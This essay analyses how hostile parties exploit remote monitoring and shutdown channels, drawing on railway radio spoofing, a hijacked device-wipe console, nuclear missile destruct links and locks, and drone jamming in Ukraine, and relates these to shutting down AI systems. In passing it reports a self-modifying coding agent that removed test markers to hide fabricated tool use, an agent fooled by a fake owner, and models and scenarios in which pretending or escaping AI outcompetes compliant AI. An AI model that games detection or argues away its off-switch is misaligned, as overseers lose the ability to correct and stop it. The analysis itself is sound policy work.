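# Adversarial pressure against the remote monitoring and shutdown of AI systems

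## How a link for oversight becomes a weakness

An oversight channel is any link through which someone away from a deployed system can monitor, correct, update or stop it. Examples include a railway's emergency radio, the console a company's IT staff use to erase a stolen laptop, and the access that lets an AI developer watch how customers use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A kill switch is narrower. It is a way to stop a system quickly, whether or not the system cooperates. AI policy now addresses both. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and in July 2026 members of the US Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Researchers have worked for about a decade on the formal theory of AI systems that let people shut them down.

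A link that lets an owner shut down an AI system remotely may also let an enemy do so, and an enemy who cannot send orders may still be able to block the owner's. Plans for remote shutdown usually assume that a well-meaning person is in control, but in a war, a criminal attack or a commercial dispute, someone else may take control first. Hostile settings may therefore favor systems that have no such link. If so, the means of stopping a machine would tend to disappear where outsiders have most reason to want it.

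Monitoring and stopping often share a single link, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other. On American freight trains, a device on the last car reports the state of the rear of the train to the locomotive and, according to SecurityWeek, also accepts commands to apply the brakes there. A railway that removed the device to prevent false brake commands would also lose the ability to monitor the rear from the locomotive.

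Different parties may hold a channel. The operator is the person or organization that uses the system and gives it tasks. The vendor is the company that makes the system and may keep some control over it after the sale. An outsider is anyone else who may want to stop or steer the system, such as a regulator, a court, the police or an enemy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that one group of outsiders, the authorities, may need emergency shutdown capacities to limit the harm from dangerous AI systems.

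Whoever has the authority to stop an AI system may not be the one able to do it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Customers had no say, and full access did not return until July 1. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats the episode as a sign that the law has settled little about who may stop an AI system. For AI agents, which act through tools and online services as well as producing text, Perez counts at least six places where somebody could intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Control of these is usually split among several firms, and halting an agent at one place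 may leave its work running at another.

### Jamming, spoofing and takeover

Jamming means blocking a signal. What the jammer gains depends on the link-loss default, which is whether a system stops, returns or carries on when its oversight channel goes silent. Railways adopted a cautious default early. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, had crews lay small explosive charges on the rail behind a stalled train. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then go forward cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Many chemical plants today are similarly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state.

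These defaults suit links that fail by accident. An attacker who can jam the link can stop any system that shuts down when it loses contact. If the system keeps running instead, the attacker can prevent its owner from stopping it. No default avoids both problems, as drone crews in Ukraine have had to learn.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the system accepts as real. Polish trains carry a radio system, Radio-stop, that applies their emergency brakes when it receives an alarm signal. Over one weekend in August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, and accused them of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. The Russian anthem reportedly played over railway radios that weekend,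 but one cybersecurity website described a prank as the most likely explanation, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). A saboteur could stop trains the same way. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, an account of an inquiry by the country's audit office, mentions disturbances from unauthorised stop signals from 2020 to 2023, so the problem predates that weekend.

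The American brake link has a similar weakness. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) that the link does too little to check who is sending commands, so an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The agency knew of no such attack. AI agents can also fail to check who is giving them orders. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone posing as an agent's owner got it to accept a shutdown order and requests to delete files and hand over administrative control.

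An intruder who takes over the real controls does not need to forge commands. In March 2026 attackers struck Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that they appeared to have used the company's own Microsoft device-management service to send a remote-wipe command to every connected device. SecureWorld's *Iran-Linked Hacktivist Group Hits Stryker in Destructive Wiper Attack* notes that administrators use the same command when an employee loses a laptop. Stryker disclosed that numerous employee devices had been remotely wiped and that it had no evidence of malicious software, according to ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026). Checking that the commands came from the genuine console would presumably not have stopped them.

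Takeover can also be lawful. A government may order a vendor to use its access, as in the Anthropic episode, or a vendor may use it under a contract the customer signed without much thought. To the operator, this can look much like an attack, since someone else has decided to stop its work. The legal difference matters much more to whether the operator should be able to resist than to whether it will want to.

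### What owners do about it

The bluntest response to a hijacked channel is to remove it. KrebsOnSecurity reported that people claiming to be Stryker employees had written online that the company told them to uninstall the management software urgently. Even if they were right, an emergency removal is weak evidence of what software a firm will run a year later.

Poland's railways took the slower course of hardening, which means keeping a channel but making it harder for others to block, forge or use. The Polish Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) described the work in a letter to parliament. The national rail network company had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with new ones able to handle a modified signal that is harder to imitate, and it planned to start analysing such a signal in 2025. The lasting remedy was a digital radio system that allows a coded stop signal. The company had installed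 it on about 1,600 of the project's some 13,800 kilometres of line and was in mediation with its contractor over the timetable. In January 2025, more than sixteen months after the weekend of false alarms, the ministry could give no completion date. The American replacement also involves committees, new equipment and several manufacturers. Hardening a shared channel is slow because everyone who uses it has to change together, and the old, forgeable signal has to stay in service until they have.

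A simpler way to limit the damage from false orders is to restrict what the signal can do. Perez notes that on current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This is meant to let passengers get out safely, but it also limits the harm from misuse. One operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018. The drawback is that stopping the train between stations depends on a driver who may be slow to respond.

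An operator can also keep its own channel for monitoring and shutdown while shutting out everyone else. On-premises deployment of an AI model does this to a considerable degree, because the customer runs the model on its own computers, out of the vendor's direct reach. The operator can still watch the system and switch it off, but for a regulator or vendor who wanted to stop that operator, the channel might almost as well have been removed. Whether a system has a kill switch therefore depends on who wants to use it, and a good deal of confusion in debates about AI shutdown seems to come from not specifying this.

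The remaining response is to change what a system does by default when it loses its link. Some researchers propose AI chips that work only while somebody keeps renewing their authorisation, so that they stop when the renewals stop. Perez sees this as a partial answer to the problem of firms judging for themselves when to halt. But an operator at war with whoever issues the renewals, or with anyone able to block them, would have a strong reason to want chips that keep working without them. In practice, owners mix these measures. A military might harden a link, keep the manufacturer off it, and have the machine carry on alone when the link fails.

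### Selection without anyone choosing

For hostile settings to push whole classes of machines away from oversight, selection pressure has to turn single events, such as one frightened owner cutting a link, into a trend. Selection pressure is the tendency of a setting to make designs with a certain trait survive, sell or spread by copying more than others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term for both biological and artificial systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the process in three parts, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. In the case of oversight, some systems have a channel for it and others do not, attacks or shutdowns strike one group more than the other, and later builders copy the systems that are still running.

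*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among companies and armies would erode human oversight in the name of efficiency. In the paper's hypothetical illustration, AI agents persuade their overseers that accessible off-switches are a "needless liability". The pressure in that story comes from rivals who move faster. An enemy who abuses the switch would make the same argument much stronger, because the liability would be real.

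Three different processes can produce uncontrollable systems, and they call for different evidence. Engineers may deliberately redesign a system after an attack, in which case the evidence is their decision and the reason for it. Buyers may prefer a product that its maker cannot disable, in which case the evidence is in sales, and the engineers may never have considered adversaries. Or the authorities may shut down every system they can reach, leaving only those they cannot. Only this last process is blind in the way natural selection is, because it can happen even if nobody involved wants uncontrollable systems. The authorities drive it by shutting down the others.

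Selection can remove monitoring even without an adversary. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and promising versions produce descendants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) reports that one descendant reached a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the test relied on to detect it. The agent was still fabricating tool use, but the scoring rewarded it for preventing detection.

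In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model the idea mathematically, in a form close to the case of forged stops. In their model, people restrict the copying of AI systems that they judge to be self-serving. This penalty removes a share π of a system's growth, and people judge wrongly with probability ε. A compliant system gives up a share c of its growth to behave well and is sometimes penalized by mistake, so its growth is proportional to (1 − c)(1 − επ). A system that only pretends to comply loses a share c_D of its growth to the pretence but avoids the penalty entirely, so its growth is proportional to 1 − c_D. A system that escapes human control loses a share c_E, so its growth is proportional to 1 − c_E.

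With c = 0.10, c_D = 0.15, c_E = 0.20 and an error rate of ε = 0.10, compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range, openly self-serving behavior grows faster. Above it, mistaken punishment harms honest systems so much that the pretenders overtake them. If ε rises to 0.20 with the other values unchanged, the range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.28, and at 0.30 compliance does not win under any penalty.

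An enemy who gets well-behaved systems stopped is, in effect, raising the error rate ε. The fit is not exact, because the model uses one error rate for both false alarms and misses, whereas a forger adds only false alarms. In these figures, pretence does best under harsh penalties. Even under the maximum penalty, escape would overtake compliance only if the cost of escape were below 0.19. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

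A missing channel is also weak evidence of selection on its own, because often nobody built one. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. When a physical or agentic system could have had a stop but did not, what was missing was usually the technical means. Neglect explains this at least as well as hostile pressure does. A convincing case for selection would show that a channel existed or that designers seriously considered one, and that a hostile act or the fear of one counted against it.

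### When removing the channel pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an owner might come to prefer a system without an oversight channel. Suppose a task is worth V = 100 to the operator. In e = 1% of tasks, the system goes wrong and does H = 1,000 of harm unless somebody stops it. A genuine stop signal gets through s = 40% of the time. An enemy forges a stop signal in f = 5% of tasks, and those tasks yield nothing.

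Per task, the channel averts s·e·H of harm and loses f·V of value, so keeping it pays when

s·e·H > f·V.

Here the left side is 0.40 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 4 and the right side is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The operator does better without the channel, even though it works as intended in two out of five emergencies. Changing one assumption reverses this result, and then changing a second reverses it back.

| Assumption | Harm averted, as the operator counts it | Value lost to forged stops | Better for the operator |
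|---|---|---|---|
| Forged stops in 5% of tasks; operator bears all the harm | 4 | 5 | Remove |
| Forged stops in 1% of tasks; operator bears all the harm | 4 | 1 | Keep |
| Forged stops in 1% of tasks; operator bears a tenth of the harm | 0.4 | 1 | Remove |

The break-even rate of forgery is s·e·H/V, or 4% of tasks, for an operator who bears all the harm, and 0.4% for an operator who bears a tenth of it.

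Jamming lowers s, which reduces the benefit of the channel. If the system carries on when the link drops, jamming alone can at most reduce that benefit to zero. But if the system stops when the link drops, every jammed task loses its value, just as it would after a forged stop, so losses from jamming belong on the right-hand side with those from forgery. This is one reason to expect that, where jamming is the main threat, operators will change the default from stopping to continuing before they remove the channel.

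The calculation probably overstates the value of the channel, because it assumes that a false stop loses only the value of the task. A hijacked wipe command also destroys data, and abruptly halting a chemical plant can release the material that the shutdown was meant to contain. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters shut down a burning locomotive, as railway instructions directed, which left nothing running to supply the air brakes of a parked oil train. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people. Nobody there intended harm, but an attacker who knows what a stop would do can choose when to trigger it.

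Two measures stand out. One is authentication, which lowers f by checking who sent an order. Perez proposes that the system verify both the sender's identity and their authority to order that particular intervention, using a mechanism that the AI agent cannot override or disable. Better authentication would have helped on the Polish railways, but it would have helped much less at Stryker, where access to the console needed protection.

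The other way to change the operator's decision is to change who bears the harm. When forged stops affect 1% of tasks, keeping the channel is worth 3 per task to everyone combined, but an operator who bears a tenth of the harm loses 0.6 by keeping it, because nine tenths of the benefit goes to people who have no say in the design. Making the operator liable for the full harm would align its incentive with everyone's. Liability would not change the opening case, in which the operator already bears all the harm and still faces 5 of losses against 4 of benefit. A law that required that operator to keep the channel would cause more losses than it prevented until somebody made the orders harder to forge.

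## Why armed nuclear missiles cannot be recalled

When the United States tests a ballistic missile, a range safety officer can destroy it in flight by remote command. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel noted that one such officer destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle broke apart, and that another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II submarine missile during its third test. By public accounts, missiles armed with nuclear warheads have no such system, so they cannot be recalled after launch.

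Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to equip operational missiles with the destruct system used on test missiles. It feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow up all its missiles in midflight, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). The paper also repeats the objection of General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, that if a missile could be recalled or blown up in flight, an enemy agent who learned how could turn it into a dud.

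Designers had a working oversight channel on test missiles but left it off the armed ones because an enemy might use it, although no enemy had ever done so. It is less clear how carefully anyone weighed that risk. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several contractors and asked former officials, including the defense secretaries Robert McNamara and Harold Brown, but found no official study of the question.

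### Frankel's proposal

Frankel thought the government had its priorities wrong. He suggested that many people looking back over the Cold War would conclude that an unauthorized launch had been about as likely as an authorized one, yet nearly all the money and thought had gone into making sure that authorized launches worked. He also cited a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised that if one of its weapons was involved in an accident, it would make every effort "to render harmless or destroy such weapon". Neither the arms-control agency's summary of the treaty nor the books Frankel consulted mentioned this clause. He saw no way to honor it after a mistaken launch without a means of destroying the missile in flight.

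Frankel proposed a "destructive action link". Sensors would report every launch to a control center, and officials would send a coded signal to destroy any missile they decided had been launched without authorization. Only people with the authority to launch could say what counted as an unauthorized launch, so they had to hold the power to destroy as well. If a president delegated launch authority in a crisis, the power to destroy would have to be delegated with it. Quietly disarming the warhead would have been the cheapest method, but Frankel opposed relying on it alone because the country under threat would see a missile coming and might retaliate unless it could also see that the missile had been destroyed.

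Frankel took objections like General Power's seriously and considered two threats, that an enemy might guess the code or steal it. With about four billion possible codes and a missile that accepted at most 100 attempts, an enemy trying codes at random would succeed against a given missile about once in 43 million flights. To guard against theft, Frankel proposed changing the codes periodically, storing them in separate places, and splitting some so that no single site held a whole one. A spy might then compromise a few missiles but would struggle to disable a country's whole arsenal.

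Frankel conceded that none of this eliminated the risk of espionage, and quoted McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." So he added a "disable code", which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct link. The link would keep working in peacetime and in a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could use the disable code to make a stolen destruct code useless.

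This ingenious answer has a gap. Some planners wanted to be able to launch on warning, before incoming warheads landed. Frankel argued that a destruct link would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real. To use that time, they would have to leave the link open while the missiles were in flight, when an enemy with a stolen code would most want to use it. The promise of no risk therefore holds only if leaders are sure they will not want to recall the attack. The disable code would also need guarding, because anyone planning an unauthorized launch would want to send it first.

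### What became of the idea

Frankel had already made the case in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988). In 1990 he asked both governments to commission high-level studies that would include independent experts as well as the people already in charge of nuclear safety. The idea has resurfaced from time to time since. Cole (2001), in a brief item in *Strategic Weapons*, reports that former Senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries fit self-destruct devices to their missiles. Nunn argued that this would protect against a launch by a renegade officer more cheaply and effectively than missile defense.

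Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, want Sentinel, the program to replace America's land-based missiles, to include a way to disarm a warhead after launch. They propose a one-way link, with codes set just before launch, and argue that officials have "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can now secure such a system. Frankel was mainly concerned with unauthorized launches, but Allen and Levin also want a president to be able to abort an attack that was properly ordered but mistaken. They cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. A link for aborting such an attack has to stay open after a legitimate order, so Frankel's disable code would defeat that purpose.

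The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes research on an automated flight-safety system for submarine-launched missiles, which would destroy a missile without a human decision. Such systems are meant for missiles that stray off course, so they would not stop an unauthorized missile that was flying toward its intended target.

Officials do not appear to have published a detailed reply to Frankel's argument about codes. Allen and Levin report that the policy is still based on the fear of electronic sabotage. Cryptography has improved greatly since 1990 but the policy has not changed, which suggests that better authentication alone was never going to be enough.

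### A lock that works before launch

The same military did accept a different control, the permissive action link, although slowly and with conditions. This is a coded lock that someone must open before a nuclear weapon can be used. It grew out of worry about American weapons stationed with allies. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) recounts a closed congressional hearing in February 1961 at which Representative Chet Holifield described how poorly protected the Jupiter missiles in Italy were. An American officer held a launch key, and all the Italians had to do to get it was hit him with a blackjack. Kennedy and Bundy stopped sending weapons to the NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

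The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for change. A State Department official who read their 1961 paper on the subject had the uneasy feeling that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. OpEdNews reprinted the archive's summary of the official's memo.

Kennedy overruled them and in June 1962 ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and the advice behind it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out five options, and Kennedy chose the broadest, at a cost of about $23 million. Wiesner assured him that the locks would not make the weapons less reliable and that any level of command could hold the combination. If necessary, leaders could release it to the American custodian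 in the field, and the weapon would be as ready for use as before.

The locks also made it safer for the Pentagon to carry out its plan to keep small nuclear weapons near the West German frontier, where Soviet forces might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) explained this in a message to a cryptography mailing list. Many senior generals still resented the order. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) attributes much of the resistance to their dislike of Kennedy and their belief that he distrusted the military.

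In 1990 the Navy's nuclear weapons at sea still had no such locks, and Frankel found retired submarine commanders "implacably opposed" to them. The same commanders were very uncomfortable with his destruct link, mainly because it might make weapons more complicated and less reliable, but they showed some preference for it over a lock if forced to choose. Frankel thought this was because a lock can prevent a captain from firing, whereas a destruct link acts only after firing and leaves the captain's authority intact.

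### The eight zeros

The Minuteman missiles, based in silos in the United States, had a related lock that controlled the missile's launch and was not built into the warhead, a distinction that Bellovin faults some accounts for missing. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, made the lock notorious in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). He wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the code to 00000000, and that the launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed in anything else. In his account, the command worried much less about unauthorized launches than about the lock interfering with a wartime order. When he told McNamara, who believed he had personally seen to the locks, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

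When the House Armed Services Committee asked about reports that the launch code for Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros, the Air Force answered that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 technical manual that gave eight zeros as the panel's normal setting and whose launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. A step for inserting an unlock code first appeared in the March 1978 manual. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which describes a plan to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. Under the plan, the code would arrive with the launch order.

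The manual describes the panel in its normal state, and the claim that the zeros stayed in place during firing depends mainly on Blair's testimony. The more important point seems secure, however. Until 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles without receiving a code from anyone outside, so the lock did not restrain crews as it was supposed to.

It is less clear whether the Air Force was defying Kennedy, as people often claim. His 1962 order covered weapons in NATO commands. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on Minuteman, according to the summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

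Blair gave different impressions in 2004 and 2015 of why the lock finally came into use. In 2004 he placed the change just after his own warnings about terrorists seizing a launch center, and Bellovin credits him with it. In 2015 he stressed that Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. This meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, so the command needed a technical safeguard to compensate. The command's history supports the staffing explanation, though outside pressure may have helped. If staffing was the main reason, the Air Force put the lock into use when doing so solved its own problem.

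### Why the lock and not the recall

A locked weapon needs a code before launch, but its crew normally needs a launch order anyway, and Wiesner noted that the code could be sent wherever the order could. An enemy who had already blocked the order would therefore gain little by also blocking the code. The exception is a commander with advance permission to fire if the president is dead or out of reach, who would need to have the code already. President Eisenhower issued instructions granting this kind of permission.

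A destruct link requires a missile to receive orders in flight, which it otherwise does not need to do. Jamming the link would not help the country under attack, because the missile would continue to its target. The danger is a forged destruct order, and leaving out the receiver removes that danger.

Timing is another reason to prefer a lock to a recall signal, because a delay before launch leaves the weapon where it is. After launch, officials would have to detect the missile, establish that nobody had authorized it and send the signal before it landed. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* puts the flight time between Russia and the United States at less than thirty minutes. Bombers, by contrast, could wait for instructions. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower approved a system in 1958 that let commanders send armed bombers towards the Soviet Union, where they would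 circle until they received orders to attack or go home. Strategic Air Command itself had proposed the system, so it was evidently willing to have a recall for a weapon that could wait.

A false destruct order also cannot be undone, whereas a lock that wrongly refuses to open leaves the weapon intact, and someone can send the code again. The generals feared losing the whole force to one stolen secret. In terms of the earlier calculation, they valued the task so highly that even a tiny chance of forgery outweighed the harm averted. Much of that harm would also have fallen on somebody else. Frankel observed that each side would benefit if the other installed destruct links. The side that installed them would benefit too, by avoiding retaliation for a launch it never intended, but it alone would bear the risk of having its missiles disarmed.

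I think the decisive difference, though, was who could insist.

Kennedy could hold back weapons that the military wanted to send to Europe, and Congress was pressing him to act. No one had comparable leverage over missiles in American silos and submarines. The Soviet government had the most to gain from an American destruct link, but it could only bargain for one. Frankel therefore wanted the subject on the agenda of the Geneva arms talks, where each side could have offered its own link in exchange for the other's.

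## Drones under jamming in Ukraine

The objection to a recall link on nuclear missiles concerned an attack that no enemy had yet made. In Ukraine, both armies attack each other's control links every day, and manufacturers can redesign a small drone far faster than a missile, so the effects of these attacks show within months. The outcome of this contest affects much of the fighting. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, that drones account for 95% of strikes on the battlefield.

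The most common strike drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into its target while watching live video from its camera. A radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the video back. The link is an oversight channel because the pilot can use it to turn the drone away. Unlike a missile, which can fly without a destruct receiver, an FPV drone also needs its link to fly. Under jamming, an army therefore has to find a better link or hand some of the pilot's work to the drone, and both sides have done both.

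### The radio race

Jamming was patchy at first. Ihor Shutyi, who commands an electronic warfare company in a Ukrainian infantry brigade, remembers almost none near Donetsk in late 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*. One of his unit's Mavics, a Chinese camera drone sold to civilians, survived for six months. In January 2023 the unit moved south to Huliaipole. Within two weeks it lost the use of three Mavics, and a larger drone crashed. Near Bakhmut, crews often lost a drone on its first flight.

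Some drone designs were vulnerable to jamming from the start. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Skydio, an American manufacturer, told CSIS that its X2 drone was easy to jam because it used fixed radio frequencies. The company had built the X2 to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan did little or no jamming. After more than 30 visits to Ukraine, it produced a model that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

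Ukrainian infantry did not want jammers at first. When the first sets reached Shutyi's brigade around September 2023, commanders saw no use for them and passed them to the reconnaissance platoons. After Russian FPV drones began attacking relentlessly in December, hitting one position 11 times in a day, the same commanders signed for jammers without reading the forms.

Jammers worked for a few months, and in early 2024 Ukrainian drivers reported enemy drones dropping out of the air in front of their pickups. Russian drones then spread across more frequencies. Because a drone could get through on any frequency left open, defenders had to cover them all. By summer a vehicle needed four or five jamming modules, and by autumn seven, which was more than a pickup's generator could power and more than infantry could comfortably carry. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems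 Forces, said that friendly jamming also frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones.

Many Russian jammers protect only a small area. CSIS describes portable sets that block signals within 200 to 300 meters of a valuable target. A pilot can fly most of the way and then lose the signal in the last few seconds, when steering matters most. A drone is therefore more likely to hit such a target if its link cannot be jammed or if it can finish the approach by itself.

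### A pilot on the end of a cable

According to Shutyi, Russian drones that trail a fiber-optic cable changed the contest at the end of 2024. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. During fighting in Russia's Kursk region in the winter of 2025, these drones overwhelmed Ukrainian supply routes, and Shutyi admitted that his side had no way to counter them. By spring, Russian FPV drones were reaching 10 km into Ukrainian-held territory, up from 3 km a few months earlier.

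Ukraine has also adopted fiber-optic drones. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones its National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and its mix may not be typical, but this is the best public figure on how a large force has responded to jamming. It is evidence against the idea that hostile settings always favor machines without oversight, because the Guard's pilots can watch the drone's video, correct its course and turn it away until impact. In terms of the earlier calculation, the cable is more dependable than the radio it replaced, which raises the chance that a genuine order gets through. It also makes forgery very difficult, because an enemy would have to reach the cable itself.

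The improvement benefits only the operator, because a cable that ends at the pilot's position gives regulators, manufacturers and courts no way to stop the drone.

Soldiers first dismissed fiber-optic drones as expensive, clumsy and unsuited to much of the terrain. A drone has to carry its cable and cannot fly farther than the cable reaches. Shutyi expected Russian models with ranges between 5 and 30 km. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, mentions photographs of Ukrainian treetops littered with discarded fiber.

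These limits help explain why several designs coexist. A drone attacking a refinery more than 1,000 km away cannot trail a cable, so it has to navigate by itself for much of the route. A reconnaissance drone is of little use unless it can send back what it finds. Shield AI, an American company, first sent Ukraine reconnaissance aircraft that relied on stronger links and rapid changes of frequency. Later in 2024 it added software for navigating without GPS, though people still needed the link to receive the aircraft's reports. After a test against seven jammers, one of these aircraft flew 95 km into contested territory and relayed the position of a Russian air-defense battery, which Ukrainian rockets then struck. Ukraine ordered more than 200 drones from the company.

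Shutyi predicted that Russia would phase out manually flown radio FPV drones at short range in favor of standard fiber-optic models, which are simpler to produce and spare the army from training crews on several control systems. New camera drones from DJI, the Chinese maker of the Mavic, still rely on radio, but they use several frequency bands and can find their own way through zones of interference. Shutyi reported that available jammers could not stop them.

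### Guidance for the last stretch

The other answer to jamming is to let the drone complete its approach without the operator. In the Ukrainian forces, "last-mile navigation" means software that takes over once the drone is within visual range and the operator has confirmed the target. With the widely used VGI-9 system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks the system onto it. The drone then needs no further commands, though the pilot can make small corrections if the radio still works. A separate mode lets the drone hold its course through a jammed area on the way there.

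This mainly changes what a drone does by default when it loses its radio link. A drone that might once have crashed now continues to its target. Its makers have kept the radio, which fits the expectation that owners facing jammers will change the default before they remove the channel.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, raising the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, though the multiple depends heavily on the initial success rate.

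| Success rate without guidance | Whose rate it is | Gain if guidance brings it to 70–80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low end of CSIS's baseline | 7 to 8 times |
| 20% | High end of CSIS's baseline | 3.5 to 4 times |
| 30% | Low end for highly skilled pilots | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| 50% | High end for highly skilled pilots | 1.4 to 1.6 times |

The headline multiple therefore fits only the top of CSIS's baseline, since it is too low for a pilot who hits one target in ten and far too high for a good one. The typical success rate is also uncertain. CSIS gives 30–50% as the usual range for highly skilled operators, but a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units' success rates had fallen to that range and that new pilots' rates could be as low as 10%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* carries the Reuters report. If the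 official was right, guidance roughly doubles a typical unit's success rate.

Nobody appears to have measured the 70–80% in a controlled trial. CSIS says that several people from different military organizations and companies agreed on the figures, but the companies benefit from favorable ones. The official who spoke to Reuters had also predicted a rate of around 80%, so some of these people may have been repeating a number already in circulation. Strikes are also hard to verify in combat. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of guidance software, told Reuters that it could not always confirm them visually because of the jamming around valuable targets. It was sure of three destroyed tanks and many hits on logistics targets.

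The success rates also depend on what counts as success and when counting starts. CSIS says that current systems put a drone within a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the tank's weak point. Drones lost on the way never use their guidance, so a rate counted from lock-on would be much higher than one counted from launch. CSIS adds that one or two guided drones can often do what used to take eight or nine drones, but this is roughly what the same success rates imply and should not count as separate evidence.

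Guidance probably still helps, especially with inexperienced pilots. Operators can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which is valuable to an army short of people. The video delay can reach two or three seconds, which is a long time when the target is a moving truck. Hills and buildings also block radio signals as a drone descends. Guidance would therefore be attractive even without jamming, so jamming does not fully explain its spread, although the official who spoke to Reuters called jamming the main problem.

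In 2024, few drones had such guidance. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built. NORDA Dynamics had sold more than 15,000 units of its software by November, when Ukraine said it could produce 4 million drones a year.

The share has grown since, but it is unclear by how much. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's newest drones don't need Starlink*, published in June 2026, refers to "a growing share" of Ukrainian strike drones that can lock onto a target without a live connection to a pilot, but gives no figure. If 70% of the National Guard's drones depend on a cable, as its numbers indicate, at most about 30% can be flying without a live link. The actual share is presumably lower, because some of the remaining drones are likely ordinary radio drones.

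Russia has nevertheless kept investing in jammers. Euromaidan Press describes a Russian system meant to cut drones off from Starlink, the satellite internet service that many Ukrainian drones use. Starlink had disabled terminals in Russian hands in February. A Ukrainian specialist put the jammer's cost at $1.5 million. It gives off so much energy that Ukrainian forces can easily find it, and one drone regiment recently struck two of them.

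### Who chooses the target

CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of "autonomous" and that its military used the term interchangeably with "unmanned". An attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 shows the difference between the two. Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the robots remotely.

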